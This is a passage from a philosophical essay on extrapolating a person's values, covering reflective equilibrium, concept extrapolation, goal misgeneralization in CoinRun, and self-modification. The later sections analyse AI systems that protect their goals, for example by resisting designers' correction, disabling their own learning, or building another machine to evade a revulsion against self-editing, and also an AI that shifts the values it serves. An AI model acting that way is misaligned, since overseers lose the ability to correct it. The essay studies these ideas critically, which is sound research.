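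This is probably the best defence of the values people have today. The woman can keep loving her husband and hoping to live, whatever philosophers conclude about persons. But if her concern depends on generalisations about the usual cases, she can't rely on it to judge an unusual one, and she still has to decide about the scan. If uploading became common, the usual cases would change.

Johnston challenged the ordinary view in his later work. *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* reports that in his 2010 book he held that someone might survive as both of the people who result from fission, and that extremely good people literally live on in the rest of humanity. He has also argued that there cannot be "personites", which would be like persons but shorter-lived, such as the part of the woman's life that runs from Monday to Friday. He thinks they would have the same moral status as persons,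 and that this would be untenable. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, draws on Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to reply that a plausible ethical theory could accommodate personites. If ordinary concern doesn't depend on a theory of persons, discovering that personites exist should not threaten it much.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, has approached the problem through machine learning. An AI may learn a concept from examples in which several features always occur together. When a later case has only some of those features, Armstrong wants the AI to work out the possible meanings of the concept, then either ask somebody or act cautiously. He calls this concept extrapolation.

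The standard test is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fitted every training level. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents tended to miss it and run skilfully to the end of the level.

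More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. A little experience of new cases may therefore help a lot. But the agent got a reward whenever it reached the coin, so its designers had already decided which goal was right. The woman can't be trained this way, because nobody can give her examples of uploads that really were her.

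*CoinRun* (2023) tested concept extrapolation using an algorithm called ACE. The ACE agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning without rewards on levels with the coin elsewhere. It compared what it saw with the situations that had and hadn't earned a reward during training, and considered two possible reward functions. It then received a single bit of information identifying which one to pursue. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. A "prudent" version, which did not receive this bit, maximised the average of the two reward functions.

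The approach succeeded in a game with two simple candidates, one of which the designers already had in mind. An AI that applied it to people's values might usefully discover that "survive" could refer to memories or to a living body, and ask the woman which she meant. Fred could have answered such a question about the diamond at once, but the woman may not be able to, because she has never meant one rather than the other.

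Armstrong has also considered what to do when several answers are equally good. *Very different very adequate outcomes* describes an AI that gives a weight q to satisfying people's preferences and 1 − q to their pleasure. Changing q from 5% to 95% would produce very different worlds, but Armstrong thinks many of them might be good enough, because people would get at least some of both. The same could apply to ways of extending someone's values to new cases. If so, an extrapolation doesn't have to find the one correct translation, as long as it doesn't ignore any of the good ones.

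That is reasonable when one choice can partly satisfy each translation. For example, the woman might choose gradual surgery over a sudden scan if she thinks it fits both ideas of survival better. But she can't compromise this way when the technician asks whether he may delete the second copy, because he needs a yes or a no.

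## Extrapolating by reflection, and whether it reaches one answer

The woman could ask the technician to wait while she thinks about the second copy. With more time and better information, she might find that she had a view after all. In extrapolation by reflection, an AI does this thinking on her behalf:

1. It builds a model of her present beliefs, wishes and habits of thought.
2. It tells the model relevant facts that she doesn't know, such as what the scan preserves and how earlier uploads have fared.
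3. It lets the model think for longer than she could, hear more arguments and discuss them with models of other people.
4. It lets the model revise its principles and judgements wherever they conflict.
5. Once the model has no wish to revise anything further, the AI asks what it wants.

This assumes that the model reaches the fifth step and would have given the same answer if it had heard the arguments in a different order. People who doubt that reflection will converge may mean that it leads somewhere too far away, that it could lead to several places, or that it is chaotic. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix another.

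### Three toy systems

We can illustrate the difference with simple rules that turn one number into another. The number stands for the state of someone's values, and each use of a rule stands for a round of reflection.

| Rule | Starting points | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 + 50 | 0 and 1 | 99.902 and 99.903 | Both 99.9999 |
| x + 0.5(x − x³) | 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.529 and −0.529 | 1.000 and −1.000 |
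| 4x(1 − x) | 0.2 and 0.200001 | 0.148 and 0.149 | 0.820 and 0.031 |

The rule x/2 + 50 has a single endpoint, 100, and each round covers half the remaining distance to it. The answer is completely reliable, but it retains almost no trace of where the person started, and someone at 0 may not want to go to 100. One participant in the online discussion behind the argument against a recognisable result had this worry, and was reluctant to call their values in reflective equilibrium their own because they expected the move there to be very aggressive. Somebody replied that the aggressiveness is nothing to worry about, because inconsistent values can be used to argue that the move is both good and bad. But the same reasoning would dismiss any objection from someone with inconsistent values. The pizza eater's preferences are circular, and he can still consistently object to becoming someone who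 wants to starve.

The rule x + 0.5(x − x³) has two stable endpoints, 1 and −1. It moves any number between 0 and 1 towards 1, and any number between −1 and 0 towards −1. The starting points 0.01 and −0.01 therefore end up a hundred times as far apart as they began. But 0.5 and 0.51 both lead to 1, so a small difference changes the endpoint only near 0. The rule leaves 0 itself unchanged, but the slightest change to it leads to one of the endpoints. A person's reflective equilibrium could be unstable in the same way, lasting only because nobody has yet presented them with an argument that would disturb it.

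The woman's beliefs about survival might depend on which experience she has first. If she first spends a month with a friend who uploaded gradually, she may accept that uploads preserve what matters and come to see her fear of dying beside a fresh upload as a superstition. If she first imagines lying in the next room while the technician prepares the injection, she may keep that fear and conclude that uploading is death. Both views are consistent, and each gives her a reason to distrust the experience that would have led her to the other.

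Under the rule 4x(1 − x), the gap between almost any two nearby numbers doubles each round on average, until it is as large as it can get. Predicting ten more rounds therefore requires knowing the starting point about a thousand times more precisely. From nearly every starting point, the numbers never settle, but they predictably spend a third of their time below 0.25 and a third above 0.75.

Marcello and Wei Dai raised the possibility that reflection might be chaotic and have several endpoints in 2008, in comments on Yudkowsky's essays about ethics. Marcello argued that small accidents, such as someone's mood when they hear an argument, could affect which arguments they come to trust. Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect the assortment of desires evolution produced to cohere at all. He later added that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so an AI could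 not find someone's one true set of values by watching them in various simulated lives.

A process can also be chaotic and have several possible endpoints. A pendulum that swings over a few magnets always comes to rest near one of them, but a difference in its starting position too small to measure may decide which one. Similarly, in Marcello's example of mood, the woman's reflection might be certain to end in one of three consistent views, but it might be impossible to predict which one.

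Nobody knows which of these systems a person most resembles. Values are not a single number, and nobody has measured how a person's values change over thousands of years of careful thought.

### What distance, muddle and spread measure

Yudkowsky's three measures of trouble match these problems only roughly. One of them, distance, is the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the present person. It measures how far an endpoint is from the person's actual decision, where distance is zero, and it also depends on how firm each step of the extrapolation was.

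Spread, or unpredictability, covers both chaos and several endpoints. It can come from chance, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations too long to carry out. But if two answers each have a 50% chance, the spread is the same whether the woman would settle on one of them or keep moving between them forever. The difference matters because the AI could describe two endpoints to her and ask which she prefers.

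Muddle, or self-contradiction, can be high even when nothing is uncertain. The person in Yudkowsky's banana example is completely predictable, but nothing anyone does will satisfy them.

Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread, so more reflection doesn't always make an answer more certain. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who can't decide whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may therefore be unsure about millions of smaller choices.

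When spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. For distance, Yudkowsky thinks a friend helping Fred should stop extrapolating at the point where Fred would no longer readily agree, and should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. This is because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in each other's lives. Yudkowsky lets an AI go further, to wishes that Fred would accept only after a long education. For wishes that Fred would find incomprehensible, Yudkowsky would let the better-educated Fred decide whether to trust them, and would want a reason that people can understand.

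The programmers can't leave every option open, because they have to start with some definition of what a person would want. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different self-consistent results. An AI could survey the results to see whether one stood out as best. If several were equally good by their own standards, he was content with any that made a nice place to live, even if something as arbitrary as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window determined which one resulted.

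### Stopping when the result approves of itself

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes an AI that extrapolates the values of its title character, a man who wants to be more altruistic. He increases his concern for all sentient creatures equally, but the line between sentient and non-sentient is blurred, so he extends his concern to all living things. By the end, he seems to value everything, living or not.

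In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI registers the example, then asks him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

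Commenters on *Mahatma Armstrong* disagreed about which of its seven steps goes wrong. One blamed the first, arguing that there is more than one way to become "more altruistic". Another pointed out that beings can differ in how sentient they are even if no sharp line separates the sentient from the rest. A third rejected only the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. If people can't agree on where a series of seven steps goes wrong, they would probably struggle to check a series of millions.

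Someone else thought that a strange conclusion was no reason to reject the series of arguments leading to it. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man is right that it would, but wrong to object to that. On this view, the person at the start should judge each step, but his opinion of the conclusion doesn't count until he has followed all the arguments.

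Armstrong suggested counting the process's endpoints. If ten trillion different starting points lead to only a thousand endpoints, the outcome may depend more on the process than on the people. Other commenters objected that there may be few endpoints because some moral answers are correct, and that problems often have far fewer good solutions than places to start looking for them. So the number of endpoints doesn't show by itself whether an extrapolation has worked, because a single endpoint could mean either that people found a correct answer or that the process overwrote their values.

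Armstrong makes a more general argument in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when their values no longer give them any urge to change those values. Only their final values therefore determine whether the process has succeeded. The process starts from the person's original intuitions, but the test for stopping doesn't include them, so a horrible set of values could pass as easily as a good one.

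Errors make this worse because they tend to stop the process too early. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to preserve human cultures and also wants individuals to be free, which is a complicated balance. If the person drops one of these values by mistake, the remaining values fit together much more simply, and the lost value is unlikely to return.

An extrapolation needs some way to restore values it drops by mistake, because otherwise longer reflection makes losing them more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose that in each round of reflection the woman has a 1% chance of mistakenly dropping her concern for privacy. If she can never get it back, the chance that she still has it after 300 rounds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If she instead has a 9% chance of recovering it in any round when it is missing, she will have it about 90% of the time, however long she reflects.

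People can also lose a value that contradicts none of their others, and a consistency check would not detect the loss. A commenter observed that most Westerners no longer try to honour their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their other values. Honouring ancestors takes effort, and the dead can't object when people stop.

Armstrong lists several kinds of remedy:

- reducing the errors
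- specifying most of the right values in advance
- staying close to the starting point
- learning what bad endpoints look like and avoiding them

One example of the last is to require the final values to be about as complex as current human values. Someone who had come to value only pleasure would fail this test. But another commenter pointed out that someone who applies different moral rules to different races would end up with simpler values by giving up the distinction, which would be an improvement.

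### Whether idealised selves have authority

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses idealising subjectivism, his name for the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He says this view has been something like his own best guess. It explains how people can be wrong about their values without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

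He contrasts people with a robot whose program states its goal of making paperclips. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that it kept the goal, but they wouldn't need to idealise it to find out what it values, because they could read the program. People have no program that states their values. On this view, their values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test a procedure by asking whether it preserved their values.

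Idealised selves may also be very strange. Someone with full information about the universe would need an enormous memory, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something he has no concept for. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and his galaxy-sized self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it sees something precious that he is missing or has become alien to him.

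He considers three ways to choose the right procedure:

- Choose one without consulting the person, such as giving them all the facts. But the facts don't say how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and the order in which the person learns them may matter. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it may call it brainwashing, and those who have read it will say it opened their eyes.
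- Ask which procedure the person favours now. They may be torn about this too, or favour one that would fix their beliefs before they had learned much.
- Ask which procedure their idealised self would favour. This is circular, and too many procedures would pass, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

Allowing more time for reflection doesn't remove the need to choose when to stop. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, he could still ask what a hundred copies would conclude after a billion years. Any stopping point seems arbitrary because a longer process might have found a mistake.

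Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell people what to value unless people choose to let them. He therefore thinks people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If the woman's model splits into one self that welcomes the scan and another that refuses it, she can listen to both, but she has to decide herself.

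This objection is stronger against CEV as an account of what is truly valuable than against CEV as a practical plan. Carlsmith distinguishes a process whose answer would *be* the truth about someone's values from one that the person would trust more than their present judgement. A practical plan needs only the second. Fred has good reason to trust a version of himself who has seen inside the boxes, even if no version of Fred is the final authority on what he should want.

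### Acting where the endpoints agree

Yudkowsky answered Marcello that an AI should act only where coherence exists. To apply this to one person, the AI could run the woman's reflection many times, varying her mood and the order of the arguments, and act only on conclusions that nearly always appear. The endpoints may agree in outline but differ in detail, just as the chaotic sequences fall below 0.25 about equally often even though their individual values differ.

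Suppose half the runs end in the view that a copy is a separate person and uploading is death, and the other half end in the view that what matters in survival continues in any upload. The technician asks whether he may delete the second copy after it has run for an afternoon. On the first view this would kill someone, while on the second she would lose an afternoon of experience. Yudkowsky gives a warning more weight than a recommendation, so the AI should tell the technician to wait. It can do so without choosing between the two views.

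The same rule works much worse for her own scan. In half the runs, the conclusion is that the scan will kill her because it destroys her body. In the other half, it is that refusing the scan will kill her because she has a fatal illness. Since refusing is also irreversible, caution doesn't favour either choice.

Some critics expect there to be almost no agreement to act on. One reply is that even a person who claims to have no coherent preferences won't hand over their savings to a stranger who asks for them. This shows that the person's preferences have some coherence now, but not that it will survive extrapolation. Another reply is that the disagreement doesn't matter much. One commenter imagined a thousand emulated copies of a single thoughtful researcher living together in comfort and discussing the future until a large majority supported a plan. The commenter agreed that slightly different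 set-ups could lead to very different plans, but would still be happy with one drawn at random.

This works only if nearly all of the possible plans are good. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would try to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. This is somewhat reassuring, but the more worrying endpoints are probably like the one in Armstrong's story, where the person reaches a disturbing conclusion by steps that each seemed reasonable.

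### Keeping each step recognisable

Another defence is to have the present person approve each change. A commenter on Armstrong's story proposed that the original man should hear the next version's arguments and accept them before the extrapolation continues. The AI would never delete the original, because he is the only basis for keeping the series of versions coherent.

Where the extrapolation ends up depends heavily on who has to approve each new version of a person's values. If each version approves only the next one, a long series of small changes can still end anywhere. If the original person has to approve every version, the extrapolation will probably stay recognisable, but a committed racist will never accept a version of his values without the racism. A compromise in the same discussion would let the extrapolation go only two or three steps past the present person, who could change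 the limit later. The size of each step would also have to be limited, because even two steps can make a large difference. For example, applying the rule x/2 + 50 twice takes 0 to 75.

Someone also suggested letting the original man argue with the last version in the series, and accepting that version's values only if it persuades him. Others asked how the AI would distinguish persuasion from hypnosis or manipulation, and what would happen if the two had different rules for a fair argument. The reply was that neither could use a method that the other, knowing all the facts, would regard as brainwashing. But then the AI has to decide which facts are morally relevant, which is a large part of the original problem.

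Yudkowsky doubted that people in the present should be able to veto the future. Americans from 1800 would have been horrified by much about the year 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought a good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people alive today. If so, horror from someone alive today is weak evidence against an outcome. But he still took seriously the idea of a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge might catch a disaster, but might also reject a moral advance like the abolition of slavery.

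Children face a version of this when they look at adults, who seem to care a lot about work and little about play. A child might reasonably want protection from becoming like that. Most adults don't regret growing up, but this is weaker evidence that the change was good than it seems, because they no longer have the values that would make them regret it.

### Treating intuitions as evidence

Armstrong objected that the test for stopping no longer takes the original intuitions into account. An extrapolation could keep them as evidence of what the person truly values, much as a scientist keeps old measurements after adopting a new theory. Each intuition might be mistaken, but a proposed endpoint would have to either account for it or explain why it was mistaken. The woman's fear in the next room would then still count against the view that she loses only a minute by dying there.

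Handling evidence in this way can also remove the effect of the order in which someone hears arguments. Suppose the woman starts with odds of 1 to 1 that uploads preserve what matters. One argument multiplies the odds in favour by 3, and another divides them by 3. If she gives both their full weight, she ends at 1 to 1 in either order. But if she ignores arguments against a view once she reaches odds of 3 to 1 for it, she ends at 3 to 1 in favour if she hears the favourable argument first, and 3 to 1 against if she hears the other one first. An AI could correct this by giving the model both arguments again and having it give each its full weight.

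The woman's intuitions can be evidence about whether she would survive the scan only if there is a fact about it. If there is, her intuitions may be clues to it, and better reasoning should bring different versions of her closer together. A commenter on Armstrong's story took this view of animal rights. If their extrapolated self disagreed with them, they would assume that it understood sentience better, but if the difference was only random drift, they would conclude that the AI had extrapolated them wrongly. But if there is no further fact to discover and only a choice to make, as on Chalmers' deflationary view of survival, more evidence need not lead both versions of the woman to the same choice.

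### Stopping short of the limit, or giving up on one

Reflection might be reliable for a while even if it has no final answer. One commenter on CEV compared it to a wide valley with a bumpy floor, where balls released high on the slope roll in roughly the same direction but settle in different hollows at the bottom. A model of the woman that is twice as intelligent and thinks for ten times as long might give a fairly stable answer, even if models with unlimited time would disagree. The commenter suggested using a moderate amount of extrapolation and treating CEV as a signpost. Nobody has shown that values have this shape, but if they do, this approach addresses the worries about both chaos and distance.

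Others doubt that values should settle at all. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* noted that no society has reached a final set of values, and that values seem to adapt to the conditions people live in. People might do better to ask how they want their values to change than to look for a final set. Perhaps no set of values is both good and completely stable under reflection.

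In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also reject a single ideal. They argue that developers should build AI systems to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm. They use the same picture of a landscape with attractors, which are states that a system tends towards, but their attractors are patterns of AI behaviour, not a person's final values. They want several good attractors for different contexts, and they want users and communities to choose the goals. Their design principles promote disagreement and many centres of oversight rather than one.

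Their main reason is the danger of paternalism, in which a system pushes people towards a narrow set of values in the name of helping them. They also cite large wellbeing surveys in several countries, which found some universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and trade-offs that vary with context. These findings fit a broad range of shared values with several distinct variants better than they fit complete agreement or complete disorder. But the surveys cover people as they are now and don't show whether their differences would grow or shrink after long reflection.

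Under Laukkonen and colleagues' approach, an AI would help the woman think about the scan and leave the choice to her. If she survived, she could also revise her view later. That protects her against an extrapolation that stops too early, as long as the person who wakes up can still change her mind and wants to be able to.

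## Extrapolating people who can rewrite their own desires

If a clinic removes a woman's fear of death on Monday, an AI that models her on Tuesday will start from someone who no longer has that fear. Its answer may differ from the one it would have given on Sunday, even though she has learned no new facts and heard no new arguments. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether people would edit their desires if they could. According to a well-known argument, a consistent agent would not change its deepest goals.

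### Why a consistent agent protects its goals

The AI researcher Omohundro predicted in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving AI that an arsonist might persuade to burn books. The AI would be content with its new goal afterwards, but it has to decide whether to accept the change while it still loves books, when it would consider the change a disaster.

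*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals (its terminal values), because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns. Bostrom adds that if software agents could swap memories, skills and personalities, it might be better to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goals would then be a large part of surviving. The woman in the clinic would probably disagree, since she would hardly feel that she lived on in a stranger who shared her values.

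### A proof and its assumptions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score to everything. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

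| Type of agent | Which utility function it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees that an edit will change its actions | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Types the command |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, and might type it by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Doesn't type it |

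At time t, the realistic agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

uₜ(this step) + γuₜ(next step) + γ²uₜ(the step after that) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Every term uses uₜ, the utility function the agent has when it chooses. But to predict what will happen at the later steps, it uses whatever policy it will be following by then. It can therefore see that if it typed the command, it would stop trying to win at chess, and that this would be bad by its present standard.

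The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that, by its present standard, would perform worse than its present policy after at least one possible observation. Switching would lower the agent's expected score, because it gives every observation some chance of occurring. An agent that chooses optimally will not switch, since it could keep its present policy instead. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, but each version will act as well, by the original standard, as the original would have in the same situation.

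Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly tautological that such an agent performs well by its original standard. The theorem is more useful for showing what the argument has to assume:

- The agent has a utility function and chooses optimally.
- It knows what each edit would do.
- It judges the future by the utility function it has now.
- Neither its utility function nor its predictions about the world depend on the edits themselves, except through the actions they lead to.

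The woman meets none of these conditions. Some of her preferences contradict each other, and she doesn't know what else would change if the clinic removed her fear. She may reason like the hedonistic agent and tell herself that she won't mind being deleted once the fear is gone. Her husband may treat her differently if he learns about the edit. People already try to change what they want, for example by paying for drugs that reduce their appetite. A realistic agent with a terminal desire to eat would not do this. Bostrom suggests that people may often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

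Meeting the conditions would not guarantee a good result. A realistic agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to learn its values gradually by changing its utility function, it might modify itself to stop learning. A person who protected her values this well would also protect any that were mistaken.

### When an agent should change its own goals

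Even an agent that judges everything by its present goals sometimes has a reason to change them. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

- Social signalling. Other people may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that it values keeping its word.
- Social preferences. Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to please or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals. Someone may want to become a person who is moved by compassion.
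- Storage costs. If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter, the agent may do better to delete it.

He also mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. They might want to become someone who loves a child that way, or they might want to be parents and accept the new goal as part of parenthood.

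Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the case of signalling in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect an AI to change its own utility function mostly when the change serves its old goals, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see its goals.

In their example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose that Alice's being nice is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice can predict this, so she is mean, and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI visibly adds a penalty of 5 to its utility function for breaking its word. Giving the reward leaves it with 7, and refusing would leave it with 5, so Alice can trust it. By its old utility function, the AI ends up with 7 instead of 0. A good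 reputation might also earn Alice's trust, but less reliably if the AI can edit itself, because it could break a promise in public and then restore people's trust by changing its goals.

Miller and colleagues think that how much an AI would change its goals depends on the competition it faced. An AI far more powerful than anyone else could keep its original goals. If it had a few serious rivals, it would probably change some of them. If it was one of many equals, all barely able to survive, it might abandon nearly everything it had valued, and the survivors might all end up with similar goals.

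They present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It counts only against a strong version of the thesis, on which this holds in every environment, and the published paper's title, as given by Häggström (2020), includes the phrase "strong orthogonality thesis".

In Everitt and colleagues' model, nobody can see an edit and respond to it, so the theorem doesn't cover Alice or most of human life. For example, an uploaded worker whose employer could inspect her mind might get a better job by making herself more loyal, and that might be the right choice by her present values.

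### Twenty small edits

Numbers make it easier to see how much a person can lose through small changes when each version of her approves only the next.

Suppose the woman is now an upload with a job, and her employer wants her to spend less effort helping other people. The weight she gives to helping them is w, which starts at 1. She provides 100w units of help, so she helps less as she cares less. The employer offers her a series of edits that each cut w by 5%, and pays for them in something she values equally at every stage.

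The first edit would reduce her help from 100 units to 95. She values each unit at 1, so she accepts when the employer offers slightly more than 5. Her weight is now 0.95. The second edit would reduce her help by another 4.75 units, but she now values each unit at only 0.95, so any payment above about 4.51 is enough. In general, when her weight is w, an edit removes 5w units of help that she values at w each, so she accepts any payment above 5w².

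| Edits so far | Her weight, w | Help she gives | Total payments | Loss as her first self counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 95 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 90.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 59.9 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 35.8 | 44.7 | 64.2 |

(The table leaves out the small amount by which each payment exceeds the cost.) The total after 20 edits is

5(1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … + 0.95³⁸) ≈ 44.7.

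She accepted every offer, and each was good by the values she held at the time. Yet her original self would have refused the whole package, because it paid 45 for a loss she valued at 64, and would even have refused the first two edits together. Asking for the entire change at once would have required the employer to pay 64, so it saved about 19 by asking in small steps.

This can happen without inconsistent preferences. She has a consistent utility function at every stage, and the offers never lead her back to where she started. Like the realistic agent, she judges each edit by the values she has at the time and knows how much less she will help afterwards. But like the ignorant agent, she makes the mistake of overlooking that the edit will also change which offers she accepts later.

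Foresight can prevent this. Suppose she knows that there will be exactly 20 offers, and that refusing one doesn't cancel the rest. She can work backwards from the end:

1. She will accept the last offer, whatever her weight is by then, because it pays slightly more than it costs.
2. If she accepts the second-to-last offer, she will therefore go through two edits, which are a bad bargain together. So she refuses it and takes only the last.
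3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, because accepting it would mean two edits in the end where she could have had one.

She goes through one edit, and her final weight is 0.95. But to reason like this, she has to predict how she will choose after an edit she has never experienced, and she can't begin if there is no last offer.

Committing in advance requires less calculation. Before the first edit, she could tell the clinic to refuse any change that would take her weight below 0.95, or to charge for every edit at her original valuation, which would make the employer pay 64. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a less exotic example. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irreversibly to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities when he retires. He wants to do this now, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his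 children.

Commitments have two difficulties. Later selves will want to escape them, and may be good at it. Omohundro considers giving an AI a revulsion to changing its own code, and expects that the AI would build another machine to run the changed code. A commitment may also hold when it shouldn't. The woman's first self may have spent so much time helping others that she was making herself ill, and a rule to keep w above 0.95 would then stop her from correcting that mistake.

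### Which self to consult

After the 20 edits, the woman values the 64 units of lost help at 0.36 each, or about 23 in total. She received 45 for them, so she thinks her first self would have been foolish to refuse. Neither self has made an error of fact or arithmetic. An AI judging whether the edits were good for her has to decide which self's values to use.

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes an offer to turn you into a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say they would never go back. Paul sees two obstacles to a rational choice. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and your friends' enthusiasm reflects vampire preferences rather than human ones. She thinks some real decisions have the same structure, such as having a first child or getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime of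 deafness. She advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become.

A powerful AI might remove much of the first obstacle for the woman. It could run a model of her without the fear of death and report in detail on how that life went. The second obstacle would remain, because the model would also have been edited. Paul's advice wouldn't help the AI much either. It can help a person choose when she can't compare the options by what they would be like, but an extrapolation is supposed to determine which option she values more.

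Pettigrew's cases show that later approval is a poor test. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waited three months, the risk would be gone. If she didn't wait, she would most likely love the child she had, prefer that child to any other, and be glad of her choice. It still seems clear that she should wait. Cheragh, a would-be novelist, can't use the test at all. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

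Relying on the present self would let Deborah avoid a terrible mistake, but it would also let a committed racist keep his racism. Some people want their present values partly overruled. Giang, in another of Pettigrew's cases, values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. An AI could accept only the changes that a person approves of both before and after. That would allow Giang's change and rule out the 20 edits as a package, but when the two selves disagree, it would in effect favour whichever self preferred no change.

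Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His own solution, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, more like a corporation than a single person, and take a weighted average of what they value. For the 20 edits, suppose that only the first and last selves count, and that they count equally. The average weight on helping is then 0.68, which makes the lost help worth 43.6. The payments come to 44.7, so the package is just acceptable. It becomes unacceptable if the first self counts for more than about 53% of the average.

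This is a reasonable way to decide, and it doesn't require pretending that one self is the real one. But a small change to the weights changes the answer, and somebody has to set those weights. The calculation was also easier than usual because both selves valued the payments equally, which gave us a common unit. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons between selves are possible. The example is also odd because the last self will exist only if the woman accepts the edits, so giving that self a vote on whether to accept them already treats a possible edit as a reason to make it.

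If there were one correct set of values, the AI could use it and ignore the differences between selves. Pettigrew considers this solution but finds it implausibly strong. Without that solution, "what she would want" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which version of her is meant. CEV's conditions don't settle this, because either self could know more and think faster.

### An AI that influences the values it serves

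So far, the AI has only observed the woman's values. In practice, an AI that advised her every day would also influence them, even if it tried not to. If it then updated its picture of what she wanted, it would be serving values it had helped create.

Participants in online discussions about AI alignment have raised this problem for whole societies. One compares it to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive wherever the vane points. The car's own motion turns the vane, so the car may go a long way without anyone having chosen a direction.

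Suppose the AI's advice moves the woman's values by one point on some scale each year, and the AI then measures them again. After 100 years they have moved 100 points. A check at the end of any year would find that the AI was serving her exactly as she wished, because it would have updated its estimate of her values to match. If something also pulled her values back each year by 10% of their distance from the starting point, they would never get more than 10 points away from it. The pull could come from fixed parts of human nature, such as the need for sleep and company, but self-modification would let people edit those too.

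Asking people whether they approve would not reveal the problem. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge it legitimate. But if the nudge leads them into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of it only because of that change. An AI that nudged people constantly would pass the test more easily the more it changed their values.

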